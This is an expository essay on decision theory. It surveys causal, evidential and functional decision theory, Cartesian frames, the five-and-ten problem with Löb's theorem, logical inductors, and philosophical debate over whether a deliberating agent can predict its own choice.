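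Sandgren and Williamson illustrate the rule with Simone, who can bet on a proposition about the past that she thinks is 99% likely. She wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. She knows that if it is true, the past and the laws of nature determine that she will not bet. CDT values the bet at $9,899.90. Sandgren and Williamson value it at −$10 because she could win the car only if the laws were different, and they call it wishful to act in the hope of different laws.

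Their theory seems to have a consequence that many causal decision theorists would dislike. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy is certain that both are deterministic, have the same inputs and can't malfunction. Then the laws of nature rule out their choosing differently, so she should ignore both outcomes in which they do. The remaining payoffs are 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so she cooperates. But if she allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a malfunction, she can no longer rule out any outcome, the ordinary calculation applies, and she defects. Sandgren and Williamson first state the theory for agents who are certain which outcomes break the laws, then consider relaxing this. Setting the threshold below certainty would only change the probability at which she switches from cooperating to defecting.

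A theory with degrees might avoid it. In *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023), Boris Kment weights the calculation by the agent's beliefs about whether facts she can't affect determine her act. Those beliefs matter to whether she should follow EDT or CDT. Kment claims this gives the right answers in both Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's cases.

### Betting on the laws

Schwarz finds another of Ahmed's cases more troubling. He discusses it in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a post about Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The agent has strong evidence for a system of deterministic laws, S. Raising her hand affirms S, lowering it denies S, and she only wants to say what is true. It seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

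Let D be the hypothesis that the state of the world 10,000 years ago, together with S, entails that she lowers her hand. D is about the distant past, so she can't affect it. If D is true and she raises her hand, S must be false, so she has affirmed something false. If D is false and she lowers her hand, S must also be false, so she has correctly denied it. Suppose she gives S a probability of 0.9 in the other two cases. Her chances of saying something true are then as follows.

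| | D true | D false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand (affirm S) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Lower hand (deny S) | 0.1 | 1 |

Lowering her hand is better by 0.1 in each column, so CDT seems to imply that she should deny a theory she thinks is 90% likely to be true. The same reasoning works however confident she is, provided she isn't certain. Williamson and Sandgren accept in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) that CDT as it stands is biased in this way. They attribute the bias to the usual account of counterfactuals, on which the laws would have been different if she had acted otherwise, rather than to CDT itself.

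Several other replies also change the account of counterfactuals. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that the standard account implies that if anything about the present were different in a deterministic world, either something would have broken the laws or the distant past would have been different. Cian Dorr accepts that the past would have been different. Schwarz reports that this view gives Ahmed's preferred answer in both cases, but that Ahmed denies that such a theory deserves to be called causal. Gallow offers an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different.

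Others deny that the agent faces a real decision. According to Schwarz, Joyce argues along these lines in a review of Ahmed's book, but ultimately defends the advice to lower one's hand. Brian Skyrms's version of CDT already gives no advice in this case. Schwarz is tempted to say there is no fact about what the agent should do, because the operation of supposing an act may be undefined for propositions like these.

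Schwarz does not share Ahmed's intuition about bets on the past. To him they look like Newcomb's problem, with the past state of the world in the role of the forecast, so he leans towards the causal answer. He also points out that CDT's answer depends on how the bet is settled. If the person offering it infers whether P is true from which bet the agent takes, the payout depends on the agent's choice and not on the past, and CDT then gives the same answer as Ahmed.

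In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga argues that a better account of supposition will not be enough. He claims that no theory that evaluates acts by supposing them can recommend both affirming well-supported laws in a case like this one and taking both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on those laws. If he is right, causal decision theorists must give up one of these answers or stop evaluating acts by supposing them.

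None of these cases requires a copy of the agent or limited computing power. CDT still runs into trouble when the agent knows every logical truth, including what the past and the laws entail about her choice. So the objection that decision theory assumes a boundary between agent and world counts against CDT even for ideal agents. Academic philosophers have developed this objection in detail independently of agent foundations, though usually in discussions of determinism.

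### Finding oneself in the model

Both CDT and EDT assume that the agent knows which variable in her model is her act, but a purely physical description of the world doesn't label any variable that way. Suppose a robot has a complete description of the factory it works in, down to the position of every particle. To calculate P(s | a) or P(s | do(a)), it has to identify the particles whose movements count as its act. If two robots in the factory run the same program and have had the same experiences, it can't work out from the description which of them it is. It also can't use what it sees as evidence until it has some view about which camera the image came from. Caspar Oesterheld has raised this self-location problem as a challenge to EDT as well as CDT.

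The robot might look for the parts of the factory that are running its program. But MacAskill has argued, as an objection to FDT, that there is no fact about which program a physical process is running until someone interprets its inputs and outputs. If so, the robot would need to choose an interpretation before it could find itself. And if it finds two robots running its program, then in the prisoner's dilemma it matters more whether its act is the movement of one or both than whether it uses CDT or EDT. If its act is the joint movement of both, cooperating gets it 2 and defecting gets it 1, so even a causal decision theorist would cooperate.

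*Cartesian Frames* gives a mathematical way to compare such choices. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of acts, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair, so it is a decision matrix with every cell filled. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who can take a seaside road, a highway or a country road, and use numbers to show how much she likes each outcome.

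| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

She deletes the last row if she commits to not taking the country road, and the first column if she assumes it won't rain. A choice can also move across the boundary between agent and environment. When a team of two people acts as a single agent, each row is a pair of choices, one for each member. Moving the second member's choice into the environment gives the frame of the first member alone. Garrabrant and colleagues call this externalizing, and they define a reverse operation that moves part of the environment into the agent.

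These operations can represent the dispute about copies if we treat the agent and her copy as a team with no environment and write down only the agent's own payoff.

| Joint choice | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 |
| Agent cooperates, copy defects | 0 |
| Agent defects, copy cooperates | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 |

Externalizing the copy's choice, which makes it part of the environment, gives the usual two-by-two table, in which defecting is better whatever the copy does. Committing the team to matching choices instead deletes the two middle rows, which leaves a payoff of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. In effect, a CDT agent uses the first frame and an FDT agent uses the second.

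The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either frame. Within each frame, the agent is formally separate from the environment and chooses freely, so the theory still needs a boundary, although one can choose where to draw it. The theory also does not yet include probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues list as future work. Without them, a frame cannot represent a copy of the agent that makes the same choice as the agent only 90% of the time.

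## How to evaluate an act the agent can prove it will not perform

A decision matrix gives an outcome for every act, although the agent will perform only one. Someone outside the problem can write down the other outcomes, but a program that is part of the world has to work them out. If the program knows its own code, it may be able to prove which act it will perform before it has evaluated the rest. It then has to work out what would happen if it performed an act that it has proved it won't perform.

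### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose a program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* describes a program that seems bound to take the $10 but takes the $5. Call the program A and its payoff U. The payoff is 5 if A takes the $5 and 10 if A takes the $10. A knows its own code and the rule for U, and it spends a long but limited time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form

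"If A takes the $5, then U = x, and if A takes the $10, then U = y"

where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

The trouble comes from reading "if" as a logical conditional, which counts as true whenever its first half is false. If A does not take the $10, then "if A takes the $10, then U = 0" is true, whatever A would have received by taking it.

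The other ingredient is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In Peano arithmetic and similar systems of axioms, if the system proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S. The system can therefore prove this conditional only for sentences it proves anyway. This may be surprising, since the conditional means only that a proof of S in the system would be reliable.

The proof assumes that the system proves "if S is provable, then S". It uses a sentence L constructed to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then S".

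1. Suppose L is provable. Then the system proves "if L is provable, then S". It can also check the proof of L, so it proves "L is provable". Together these give a proof of S.
2. So if L is provable, S is provable, and by the assumption S then holds.
3. Step 2 establishes "if L is provable, then S", which is equivalent to L. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves L.
4. Having proved L, it can prove "L is provable", and S follows by step 2.

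To apply the theorem to A, let S be the sentence "if A takes the $5, then U = 5, and if A takes the $10, then U = 0".

1. Suppose S is provable. If A searches for long enough, it finds a proof of S, and since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
2. U is then 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. A does not take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. So if S is provable, then S. This follows from A's code and the rule for U, so the system can prove it.
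5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.
6. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

A makes no logical mistake. S is true, but only because A acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching longer would not help, since it makes A more likely to find the proof.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument confuses whether a sentence is provable with whether A's search finds the proof. Step 1 does need a link between the two, because Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, while A eventually stops looking. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for agents with limited resources, so the difficulty isn't confined to ideal reasoners. The theorem can also help such agents, as Critch uses it to show that bounded programs able to write proofs about each other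 can both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

Benja Fallenstein first noticed the problem, and Vladimir Slepnev built a concrete case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). In his example, one program searches for proofs and another checks them and acts. The second program accepts only valid proofs, but the first still leads it to take $5 instead of $10. Slepnev concludes that valid mathematical arguments can make such an agent choose arbitrary acts, depending on which arguments it receives.

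A's code may look rigged, since A takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. So Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that treats the two bills alike and acts on the first proof it finds about both. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is short. But if the $10 arrives only after a long calculation, the genuine proof must follow that calculation to the end, while the spurious proof can skip it because it relies on the program never taking the $10. Slepnev adds that if the calculation ended in $0 instead of $10, the program might correctly take the $5 for the wrong reason.

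Some programs that act on proofs are not vulnerable. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein compares programs that maximize with programs that "satisfice", which perform an act once they prove that it yields at least some fixed amount. A satisficer with a threshold of $7 can't take the $5, because it would first need a proof that taking the $5 yields at least $7. If it found one, it would take the $5, so the conditional would be false rather than true by default, and a sound system would not prove it. But someone has to choose the threshold, and a satisficer with a threshold of $4 could take either bill. Fallenstein also considers programs that keep to a fallback option unless they can prove that something else is better. These have the same problem as maximizers, because they have to evaluate a fallback they may not take. A is such a program, and its fallback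 is the $10.

### Acting against one's own proofs

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before considering consequences, the program looks for a proof that it won't perform some act. If it finds one, it performs that act at once. A proof that the program won't take the $10 would therefore make it take the $10, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If the axioms prove only truths, no such proof exists. The program then considers consequences without having ruled out any act, proves how much each act yields, and takes the $10.

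Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, asked whether a less drastic method would work. His programs use a "halting oracle", a hypothetical device that reports whether a given sentence is provable. For each act, the program checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that the oracle reports is provable for that act. It then performs the act with the highest recorded payoff.

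Suppose the program begins with payoffs of $5 for taking the $5 and $0 for taking the $10. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, the oracle would confirm the $0 payoff, and the program would take the $5. The proof would make its own conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. Now suppose the program begins with $10, the highest possible payoff, for both acts. A proof that it won't take the $10 would lead the oracle to confirm a payoff of $10 for that act, and the program would take the $10 because it settles ties in favour of that act. This would contradict the proof, as under Nesov's rule, so no such proof exists.

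Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a program given only the possible acts and payoffs, starting with the highest possible payoff for every act is the only order that guarantees the best choice. He takes this as some evidence that a logically omniscient agent may have to severely limit its self-knowledge. The evidence is weak, though, because the theorem covers only one simple class of programs.

He is not happy with the repair either, because the program deliberately undermines its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. The obvious version is to perform any act with probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical theories, this might only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal.

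The program could get the $10 much more simply by replacing its own code with a variable in its description of the world, then calculating what the world would pay any program that took each bill. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this gives the right answers when payoffs depend only on the act. He doesn't adopt it because he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction. If the program replaces itself with a variable but leaves its copy in the next room as it is, it loses the logical connection between their choices. CDT does something close to this, and it has no difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. The difficulty arises in theories meant to treat the agent's choice as information about everything else that runs the same program.

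### Uncertainty and exploration

A program that assigns probabilities has a simpler version of the problem. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, then the probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 is zero divided by zero. Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that many people, from Kolmogorov to the philosopher Alan Hájek, have denied that such probabilities are undefined. Hájek, for example, argues that the probability of a proposition given itself should be 1, whether or not the proposition has a probability of its own. But the program can learn little from this about how much money to expect if it takes the $10, and even less if taking the $10 contradicts a theorem about its code.

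One could instead make sure that the program is never certain which action it will take. For example, it might know its code perfectly but not trust its hardware. *Embedded Agency* gives two reasons why this often fails. First, if the program is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still work in the case where it does. Second, the conditional probabilities may exist but be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A robot with damaged circuits would probably fail in other ways too, so the robot expects going right to turn out badly and keeps going left, even if the right path is better.

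Another remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally performs each act at random to learn what it leads to. The robot would then sometimes go right with its circuits intact. Exploration works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore, since otherwise it could treat those occasions as a separate kind of case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. One way to arrange this is to have the agent do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do, which is a probabilistic version of the chicken rule.

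Exploration is dangerous when one of the acts is disastrous. It can also mislead the agent, because performing an act unpredictably may have different effects from performing it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read her source code. She might profit from a rare, random theft, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or might excuse it as an anomaly. But if she concluded that stealing is profitable and made it her practice, the interviewer would see that in her code and not hire her.

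### Two obstacles for logical inductors

Wei Dai's original version of UDT evaluates each policy by conditioning on the logical statement that its algorithm follows that policy and calculating the expected utility, rather than by searching for proofs. This requires probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 for statements about its own code. Logical inductors supply such probabilities by setting prices for bets on logical sentences so that no efficient trader can exploit the prices. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, explains why they are not enough.

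The first obstacle is that nobody observes the results of acts the agent doesn't perform. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day and takes whichever bill has the higher expected payoff according to a logical inductor's conditional prices. One very rich trader bets that taking the $5 yields $5 and that taking the $10 yields nothing. Each bet is conditional, so it lapses if the agent doesn't perform the act. The agent takes the $5, so the trader's first bet is correct and its second lapses. The trader loses nothing and can repeat the bets the next day. Garrabrant concludes that, for some logical inductors, the agent keeps taking the $5.

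A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested funding traders to keep the probability of every act above some minimum. Another replied that this would not make the rich trader lose money, because its bad bets lapse unless the agent takes the $10, whatever probability the inductor assigns to that. A different suggestion was to require the inductor to follow the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and to give probability 1 to whatever the agent has already proved, which does make the agent take the $10. But the example is meant to represent harder problems, in which the agent can't prove what its acts lead to and has to generalize from experience.

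With exploration, the agent learns to take the $10 on nearly all days. To show what goes wrong in other problems, Garrabrant adds a large reward for being predicted to take the $5, where the predictor has the same beliefs as the agent. For example, suppose the agent receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent takes the $5, and that it explores the act it favours less 1% of the time.

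| | Takes the $5 | Takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent usually takes the $5 | $5 + $99 = $104 | $10 + $99 = $109 |
| Agent usually takes the $10 | $5 + $1 = $6 | $10 + $1 = $11 |

The predictor doesn't know when the agent will explore, so exploring doesn't change the prediction. Whatever the agent usually does, it finds by experiment that the $10 pays $5 more. It settles on the $10 and receives about $11 a day, when it could have had about $104. A causal decision theorist would accept this reasoning, but the agent was meant to be evidential.

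The second obstacle concerns how UDT should treat facts that the agent has computed and not observed. Suppose the agent has computed a binary digit that a much more powerful predictor doesn't yet know. If the digit is 1, the agent receives an extra $100 provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had the digit been 0. Before computing the digit, the agent would think 0 and 1 equally likely. Taking the $10 whatever the digit is has an expected value of $10. Taking the $5 only if the digit is 0 has an expected value of

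½ × $5 + ½ × ($10 + $100) = $57.50

But an agent that knows the digit is 0 has nothing to gain by taking the $5, so it takes the $10, and the predictor expects this. (The $100 is an invented figure; Garrabrant specifies only a large reward.)

If the digit were a coin toss, UDT would have the agent go back to the probabilities it held before seeing the coin. But a logical inductor's earlier prices, set when it had done less computing, do not amount to a prior over all the ways the computations might turn out. Garrabrant thinks the problem is common, although this example is contrived. People without a secret sometimes refuse to answer questions, even though it does them some social harm, so that refusing won't arouse suspicion when they do have one. An agent that hasn't yet computed the digit would want to rewrite itself to take the $5 if the digit turns out to be 0. Garrabrant considers it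 a flaw in any decision theory that its followers want to replace it.

### Supposing something impossible

All these repairs are meant to keep the agent from having to suppose something it knows is false. FDT instead has the agent suppose it, which requires logical counterfactuals.

Garrabrant once conjectured informally that an outcome is a real consequence of an act if there is a short proof that the act implies the outcome and no comparably short proof that the agent won't perform the act. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a program that can perform one of two acts. Act 1 pays $10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and nothing if it isn't. Act 2 pays $5. The program performs act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 would pay $10.

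Mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so act 1 would apparently pay $10. But Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. If it proved that act 1 would pay $10, it could also prove that the program performs act 1, and therefore prove its own consistency. So the program performs act 1 only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, in which case act 1 pays nothing. This makes "If the program performs act 1, it gets nothing" a theorem with a fairly short proof. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the program won't perform act 1, since that would also prove its consistency. The conditional therefore passes the test, although choosing an act surely can't make arithmetic inconsistent.

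Schwarz's referee report raises three worries about the counterfactuals that FDT needs. The first is about how suppositions work in mathematics. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and accepts whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, everything follows from them. For example, if FDT recommended two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

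The second worry is that the agent's probabilities become incoherent when she supposes that her procedure has an impossible output. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic under this supposition, but arithmetic entails that the procedure does not have that output. She is then certain of some premises and certain that one of their consequences is false, which violates the probability axioms. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that they can adapt Joyce's representation theorem to FDT, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes that supposing an act leaves the agent's probabilities coherent.

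Schwarz's third worry is about what an agent should hold fixed when she supposes that FDT's function has a different output. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently, such as a match failing to light. But a mathematical function has no time or place, and this one determines what to do in many decision problems. Suppose its output is "refuse" for one kind of bet and "accept" for another. If an agent supposes that the output for the first is "accept", may she assume that the output for the second is unchanged? If not, FDT might recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

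Schwarz also asks why the supposition has to be impossible. An agent could suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem, which is contingent because such agents could exist. FDT can't use this suggestion as it stands, since its agents are certain that they follow FDT and hold that knowledge fixed. Schwarz says that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why the agents should hold it fixed.

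Abram Demski's answer to the second worry is that a theory of logical counterfactuals need not start from coherent probabilities, because logical inductors have many of the virtues of probability functions without being certain of everything that follows from what they know. But he concedes that this does not yet supply the counterfactuals. So far, researchers have used logical induction only to define a logically uncertain form of conditional probability, which is closer to EDT and agrees with FDT in some problems but not in general. Garrabrant's first obstacle shows that this is far from meeting Schwarz's first worry. Just as a proof system lets any conclusion follow from an act that the agent won't perform, an inductor can let a trader bet on any such conclusion at no risk.

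Demski says that what a logical counterfactual holds fixed may be subjective, like a Bayesian's prior probabilities, rather than a fact the theory has to discover. He admits that a theory with more such freedom is worse than one with less. He also points to toy models that make the idea precise, such as modal UDT, which treats an act as possible if the agent can't prove that it won't perform it. A deterministic program therefore still has several possible acts to compare. The counterexample above is a reason to be wary of such models, because its program reasons in much the same way and settles for $5.

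Demski defends FDT but calls the difficulty so grave that it would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it. He argues that none can, because even EDT must handle an agent that can deduce its own act, unless someone shows that no computable agent could be in that position. His claim that CDT cannot avoid the difficulty is considerably weaker, now that he has withdrawn his argument from physics.

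### Can a deliberating agent predict her own choice?

Philosophers have asked a similar question about people for decades. Can someone who is still deciding between red and white wine think it 70% likely that she will have the red? Wolfgang Spohn held in 1977 that an adequate decision model "must not explicitly or implicitly contain any subjective probabilities for acts". Isaac Levi's slogan for much the same view was "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with indeterminate probabilities* (2013) applies Spohn's principle to games and infers that players can't start with probabilities for their own future moves.

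Levi argued that decision theory could not guide an agent who predicts her own choice. Suppose a rational agent choosing between $5 and $10 has probabilities for what she will choose. According to Levi, she must be certain that she will choose rationally, so she gives taking the $5 a probability of zero. But an option is open to her only if she regards taking it as a serious possibility. Taking the $10 is therefore her only option, and the advice to maximize expected utility rules nothing out. Since the advice does rule things out, Levi concludes that she can't have probabilities for her own choice.

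In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects several steps of the argument. A rational agent need not be certain that she is rational, because her rationality is contingent and her evidence about it may be mixed. She can also be sure that she won't do something and still be able to do it. Even if she is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not yet have worked out which choice is rational, and until she does, the inferior options remain possible as far as she can tell.

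Levi might answer that an ideally rational agent works this out immediately. Hájek replies that such an agent doesn't deliberate at all, so the thesis should be "rationality crowds out deliberation". He quotes Robert Stalnaker's remark that deductively omniscient agents don't need to deliberate, in the sense of figuring out what to do. If Stalnaker is right, the debate about what agents can believe while they deliberate is already about agents with logical limits, though its participants rarely describe it that way.

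Hájek also argues that the ban extends to events other than the agent's own acts. If he is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then he can't have a probability for her worrying. If he is sure that his twin will choose as he does, he can't have one for his twin's choice. This is a serious restriction for Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Włodek Rabinowicz had earlier objected that, under the ban, some of an agent's probabilities would vanish when she began to deliberate and reappear when she stopped.

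Other philosophers make self-prediction part of deliberation. In Brian Skyrms's model, as *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes it, an agent begins with a probability for each act. These probabilities are evidence about the states of the world, so she uses them to calculate expected utilities, shifts her probabilities towards the better acts, and calculates again. She stops when she is certain of one act or when further thought no longer changes her probabilities. The agent in Death in Damascus who settled on a 50.05% chance of staying stopped for the second reason. James Joyce defends a similar model, in which the probabilities express partly formed intentions. But he thinks "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy, since an act's probability cannot itself be a reason for it.

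In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend a version of Levi's thesis and argue that much of the dispute is about words. They first argue that gaps in an agent's probabilities are harmless. While an airport arrivals board is refreshing, it shows no arrival time, and nobody concludes that something is wrong with arrival times. Similarly, if Miss Marple was 75% sure that the butler did it and is now pacing the garden, thinking over new evidence, reporting that she is 75% sure would be misleading. Deciding is also a way of updating, so an agent's probabilities should have similar gaps while she decides.

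Liu and Price's second point concerns what philosophers call the transparency of first-person thought. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally think about the weather, not about your own psychology. Likewise, if the owner of a guest house asks whether you will have toast this morning, you answer by deciding about the toast. If she then asks whether you *expect* to order toast, she is in effect repeating the question. You can know what you are going to do, but you know it by making up your mind, not by weighing evidence about yourself. Liu and Price allow that your phone might predict your order while you dither, but they don't count the phone as part of the agent, because it bears no responsibility for the decision.

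Liu and Price (2018), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Joyce's thesis of evidential autonomy is in effect Levi's thesis in different terms. On this reading, Joyce and Levi agree more than they think, since both deny that an agent's probabilities for her acts should guide her while she weighs the options. That seems a fair way to reconcile the two, but it makes Levi's ban on such probabilities much weaker. An agent may then have probabilities for her acts, as long as she doesn't use them to guide her deliberation.

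Haim Gaifman's "Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice" (1999) compares puzzles about choice with paradoxes about truth. In one example, someone offers you an empty box or a box with money in it, and promises a much larger bonus if you choose irrationally. Taking the empty box looks irrational, so it earns the bonus. But the bonus makes it the rational choice, so it doesn't earn the bonus. This reasoning is circular in the same way as reasoning about whether the sentence "this sentence is not true" is true. Gaifman therefore requires rational choice to be acyclic, meaning that the reasoning leading to a choice may not depend on a premise about that choice.

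### A rule for deliberation and a program that breaks it

Levi's argument and the five-and-ten problem start from the same difficulty. An agent who already knows what she will do has trouble treating the alternatives as things she might do, so it becomes unclear what comparing them means. Levi, Spohn and Gaifman respond by restricting what may count as deliberation. Researchers in agent foundations need more than this restriction because they want to specify a program, and a program that can prove things about code can also prove things about its own code.

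A's proof contains no circular steps, although A's reasoning looks like the kind of circle that Gaifman's requirement excludes. A takes the $5 because of what it has proved about the $10, and what it has proved is true because it takes the $5. But Löb's theorem lets A reach that result through an ordinary proof, a finite list of sentences in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A programmer therefore couldn't enforce acyclicity by checking proofs for circular steps. She would have to restrict what A may prove about itself or what it may do with the results.

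The chicken rule is probably the closest equivalent in code to Levi's ban, because it ensures that the program can't prove which acts it will avoid. It limits the program's self-knowledge but not what others can prove, so a predictor with stronger axioms or more time can still deduce the program's choice. Levi's ban doesn't rule out such a predictor either, since its defenders accept that other people can predict a deliberating agent.

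Liu and Price's account is harder to apply to A. They can set the phone aside because it predicts the decision without making it. A's search for proofs is its decision procedure, so there is no separate predictor to set aside. They might say that A doesn't deliberate in their sense, because it takes no responsibility for what it does. Even if that is right, A's designer would still want it to take the $10.

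People seem to manage without either the ban or the chicken rule. *Embedded Agency* points out that someone offered the two bills knows she will take the $10. If she asks herself what would have to be true for her to take the $5, she may come up with something absurd, such as that she has gone blind. She still sees that taking the $5 would leave her with less money, and she takes the $10. A, by contrast, is about to take the $5 because of an equally absurd belief about the $10, and nothing in its reasoning can correct that belief. Demski and Garrabrant do not claim to know what people do differently. They also doubt that giving up logical omniscience is enough to solve the problem. A's case supports this doubt, since A has only a limited time to search for proofs and still takes the wrong bill.

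## Newcomb's problem for an agent who knows every logical truth

An ideal agent knows what every program outputs on every input, but she can't deduce what she will do from this alone. She must also know which program she is running and what its inputs are, which are contingent facts. How much decision theories differ on Newcomb's problem therefore depends on how much she knows about herself.

### An agent who does not know her own program

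Suppose the agent runs one of two programs. In Newcomb's problem, one outputs "one-box" and the other outputs "two-box". She knows this because she knows every logical truth, but she doesn't know which one she runs and thinks the two equally likely. The predictor has examined her program and forecasts its output correctly 99% of the time.

Her uncertainty is entirely empirical, and an engineer could resolve it by reading the label on her circuit board. If she follows EDT, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as before. If she follows CDT, she uses the unconditional probability that the opaque box is full, which is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. So EDT and CDT can disagree about Newcomb's problem even when the agent has no logical uncertainty.

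She must be ignorant of something about herself for this to work. If she knew her probabilities and utilities, and knew that she would follow EDT, she could deduce that she will take one box. Some philosophers would say an agent with such gaps isn't ideal, though the standard theories don't strictly require self-knowledge. Isaacs and Levinstein point out in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* that nobody can feel the difference between a probability of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358.

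### An agent who can deduce her choice

Now suppose she knows her program and its inputs. The program outputs "one-box", and her hardware never fails. She is certain that she will take one box, and she thinks the opaque box is 99% likely to be full.

EDT values one-boxing at $990,000. Valuing two-boxing requires the probability that the box is full given that she takes both, which on the usual definition is zero divided by zero. If her program had output "two-box", two-boxing would be worth $11,000 and the value of one-boxing would be undefined. EDT therefore provides no grounds for criticizing either program. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that, according to EDT, an agent who is certain she will perform an act should perform it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz guesses that they think any number is greater than an undefined one, and says he doesn't know why anyone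 would find that plausible. He seems to be right, since an act isn't bad just because its value is undefined.

One could treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that they are defined even for acts with probability zero. An agent who is certain she will take only one box would still have to decide how likely the opaque box is to be full if she takes both. If she imagines taking both because she has a different program, the predictor would probably have noticed, and the box is probably empty, but it is probably full if she imagines that her hardware failed after the forecast.

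The second possibility becomes real if her hardware has a one-in-a-million chance of doing the opposite of what her program outputs, and the predictor can't foresee such a failure. Every act then has a positive probability. Since she already knows her program, she learns from her act only whether the hardware failed, so the box is 99% likely to be full whichever act she performs. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $991,000.

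EDT now recommends taking both boxes, so a program that outputs "one-box" doesn't follow EDT. A program that outputs "two-box" does follow it, because an agent who knows she is running that program thinks the opaque box is 1% likely to be full, which makes one-boxing worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. So an EDT agent who knows her own program, and has a tiny chance of an unforeseeable malfunction, two-boxes.

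CDT gives the same figures whether or not her hardware can fail, at least on some formulations. Robert Stalnaker's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, uses the probability of the conditional "if she took both boxes, the opaque box would be full". That conditional is true if the box is full in the nearest possible world where she takes both, so it doesn't matter that she is certain she won't. Lewis's formula works too, because the contents of the box and her act together settle what she gets. Brian Skyrms's formula allows for effects that remain uncertain:

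U(a) = Σ P(K) Σ P(C | K and a) · u(C, K, a)

K covers everything she can't influence, and C covers what she can. The inner probability is undefined when she is certain she won't perform *a*. This doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem because nothing in C is uncertain, but it would if, for example, the transparent box held a lottery ticket whose prize depended on how she picked it up.

Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, argues that an agent who is sure that determinism is true can't consistently deliberate using CDT, because one of the two values she is trying to estimate is undefined. He concludes that CDT requires agents who disbelieve in determinism. This may be too strong, because a dependency hypothesis specifies what each act would lead to and need not specify which act she performs. The value of the act she doesn't perform is undefined only if there is no fact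 about what would have followed from an act that the past and the laws ruled out. On the usual accounts of counterfactuals, there is such a fact.

FDT has more trouble. An FDT agent is certain that she follows FDT, so if she also knows every logical truth, her own probabilities and her causal graph, she knows what FDT outputs. To calculate an expected value of $11,000 for two-boxing, she must suppose that FDT outputs "two-box" here, which she knows is impossible. Without a theory of logical counterfactuals, she can't compare her options, just as an EDT agent can't when her other option has no defined expected value. A logically uncertain agent might at least assign some probability to FDT's recommending two boxes.

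### An agent who can deduce the forecast

If the predictor is a deterministic program, and she knows that program and its inputs as well as every logical truth, she can deduce the forecast. She might as well be looking through the side of the opaque box. (She can't be someone who deduces the forecast and then does the opposite, because no predictor could be reliable about her.)

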